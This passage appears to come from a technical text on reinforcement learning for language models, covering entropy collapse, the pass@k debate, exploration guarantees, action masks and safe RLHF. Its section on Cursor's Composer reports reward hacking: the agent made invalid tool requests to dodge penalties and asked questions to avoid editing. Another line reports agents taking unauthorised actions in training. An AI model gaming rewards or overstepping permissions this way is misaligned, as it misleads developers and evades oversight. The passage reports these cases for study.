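Related work also finds that the limits on each update affect entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the upper limit raised entropy, removing the lower one reduced it, and suitable limits can prevent a collapse without a bonus or a penalty. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies the variety of the training data and off-policy updates as further causes of collapse. It traces the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages and proposes changing their weight in the update.

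These gains don't carry over reliably. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several remedies on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and finds no ranking that holds for both sizes and all measures. With GTPO, entropy fell almost to zero early in training, yet the larger model still solved 71 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set. Clip-Cov did best on average at the smaller size, but at the larger size its MATH500 score fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps. The model's responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and hardly any contained a final answer in the required form. So a developer can't treat entropy as a target in itself, because average entropy can be high whether a model spreads its probability over useful alternatives or over nonsense.

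### New solutions or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training finds new solutions or makes existing ones more reliable. Much of the argument concerns *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. If each response is correct with probability p, then

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves problem A with probability 0.3 and problem B with probability 0.02, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.0005. The average success rate on a single try rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 256 tries per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from nearly 100 to 56 per cent, because the trained model rarely solves problem B.

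Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, observed this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with one try, but the untrained ones overtook them as the number of tries, k, grew. On one test with 128 tries, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems before training than after it. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

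An objection is that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and that this is more likely with many tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a response only if its reasoning is also correct, and finds that training helps for every number of tries k. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand. In one set, the untrained model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. They also tested the models on programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely to pass all the checks.

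Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls for large k but give a different explanation. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its success rate is probably high enough that at least one of 256 tries would almost certainly succeed. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can still narrow the distribution. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, pass@1 rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

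Some problems that the untrained model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, although more problems later went from solvable to unsolvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 rose above that of the untrained model on difficult tests. This is good evidence that ordinary training hides some gains. It doesn't show that the solutions were new, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

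Problems that the model never solves remain the hardest to learn from because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, they provide no successful response to reinforce. The paper proposes teaching the model through a sequence of problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can create new abilities by improving the parts of a task separately. If a solution has five steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.1, it succeeds once in 100,000 tries. If training raises each probability to 0.8, it succeeds about once in three. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but to its users, the ability to solve the whole problem is new.

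The dispute was still open in late 2026. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes work in which starting the untrained model's response with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from training, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability. A softmax gives every solution a positive probability, so the untrained model can in principle write any of them. Whether a solution counts as new then depends on how many tries the researcher allows.

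### The nearest thing to a guaranteed schedule

The entropy remedies don't ensure that the model tries any particular response, so they can't replace a GLIE schedule. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes methods that favour rarely seen answers. These methods are closer to counting visits, as E3 does, but a model can give an answer often without having tried every way of reaching it.

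*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) comes closest to a guarantee. The goal is to find the policy that maximizes reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. Let C be the largest factor by which this policy makes any response more likely than the starting model does. C is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the starting model to find a good one. On the hardest problems, any algorithm in the paper's framework must draw at least about C responses, or exp(R/β) if that is smaller, where R is the largest possible reward.

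The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to the target with high probability. The number of responses it draws is polynomial in C and in the number of reward checks, and the number of checks doesn't depend on C. The proof assumes that training changes only the weights on a fixed set of features, as if a developer froze all but the last layer of the network.

This is a finite-time guarantee like E3's, with similar limits. A developer usually doesn't know C in advance. The target also stays near the starting model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the target can make a response at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely, so a solution that began with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would still practically never appear.

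### Banning a token and banning an outcome

A developer can use an action mask to stop a model from ever writing a given token, but most prohibitions concern what a text does rather than which tokens it contains. Suppose a company wants its model never to reveal an unreleased product. If the developer masks the product's name, the model can still describe the product or translate the name. If the name is also an ordinary word, the mask blocks harmless uses of it too.

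Many sequences lead to the same outcome, and their probabilities add up. If the model reveals the product in one response in 1,000 and the mask stops 99 per cent of these, the model still reveals it about 1,000 times in 100 million responses. If revealing the product earns a high reward, further training will make the remaining wordings more likely. A shield could in principle block every wording that reveals the product, but it would need a model of what each unfinished text could lead to. Engineers can write such a model for a water tank, but they can't model everything a reader might learn from a sentence.

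Outcomes that depend on tools are easier to ban. A language-model *agent* can search files, run commands or send messages only by writing a request that other software carries out. If the agent's account lacks permission to delete customer records, the software rejects any request to delete them, however it is worded. This restriction masks the outcome from the first step of training, before the model has learned anything, provided that the software enforces it correctly and the agent has no other way to delete the records.

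A penalty in the reward, by contrast, has no effect until the model has committed the violation and the developers have detected it. Even then, the softmax leaves the violation with a positive probability. But a penalty can cover things that no permission system can express, such as rude or misleading answers. It can also be quite mild, whereas withdrawing a permission blocks legitimate uses along with harmful ones.

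In 2026, laboratories reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions during training or testing, and paused some of their training.

### Models that keep learning from their users

Most of the exploration described so far takes place before release. A frozen model still samples its tokens at random when people use it, but the results don't change its weights. Its developers may train a new version on records of that use, usually months later.

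Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates a model much faster. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Cursor releases a new version of the model, collects programmers' responses to its suggestions and uses them for the next update. The release and data collection take one and a half to two hours. Frequent releases keep the training on-policy, which Cursor's policy-gradient method requires.

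Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer accepts with probability p, a suggestion is worth

> 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25 per cent. The trained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. For the same number of requests, that means about 1 per cent more accepted suggestions and considerably fewer interruptions.

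Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain mention no exploration floor, but one could be useful with this reward. When the model shows no suggestion, there is no feedback on whether the programmer would have accepted one. If the model almost never makes suggestions in some kind of file, it may not adapt to a change in how people work there. A bad suggestion does little harm, because the programmer can ignore it.

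Cursor later extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the company releases a new version as often as every five hours. Before each release, it runs tests to check that the new version isn't significantly worse. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

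The developers also report two ways in which the reward taught the wrong behaviour. At first, the training discarded every example in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool. The agent learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then wasn't penalised for failing. El Mhamdi and colleagues could prove that deleting interrupted steps was harmless because the decision to interrupt didn't depend on the action. Here, the agent's own action determined which data the program deleted. The developers fixed this by counting invalid requests as bad examples.

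In the other case, the agent avoided penalties for bad edits by asking the user questions instead of editing. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. Both problems emerged in a system that people were already using. Tests before release can catch such behaviour only if someone has thought to measure it.

### Keeping every policy within a limit on harm

Many developers train models on human judgements of which response is better, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People may read harmful responses during this training even if the final model is safe. The log-barrier method of Chen, Huang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, aims to keep the policy within a limit on harm throughout training.

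At each step, the method makes small random changes to the model's parameters, and people compare the responses from before and after the changes. Each changed model is also a policy, so it has to meet the limit too. People also judge whether individual responses are acceptable, which gives a cautious estimate of the safety margin. The size of each update is based on this estimate, so that no update uses more than half of the remaining margin.

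With high probability, all the policies then stay within the limit. The proof requires a starting model that already meets the limit by some margin. It assumes that small parameter changes have a bounded effect on behaviour, and that people's judgements depend on the true quality of a response in a known way. Near the limit, there must be some change that increases every margin that is small. Finally, the program must be able to use the same random numbers for both responses in a comparison.

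Chen, Huang and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters, but trained only eight parameters in a small added component. Other models simulated the human judges. Over three runs, the method never exceeded the limit on harm, and it raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74. A Lagrangian method reached 2.94, but 43.5 per cent of its policies exceeded the limit.

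The number of judgements required is a serious obstacle. With the settings in this experiment, each run used about 157 million simulated judgements. The theoretical bound includes a term that grows with the fifth power of the number of trainable parameters, so increasing the number of parameters from 8 to 80 would multiply that term by 100,000.

As with other cost budgets, the limit applies to a policy's expected score. If a harmless response scores 1, a harmful one scores 0, and the average must be at least 0.99, then every policy can comply even if one in a hundred of its responses is harmful.
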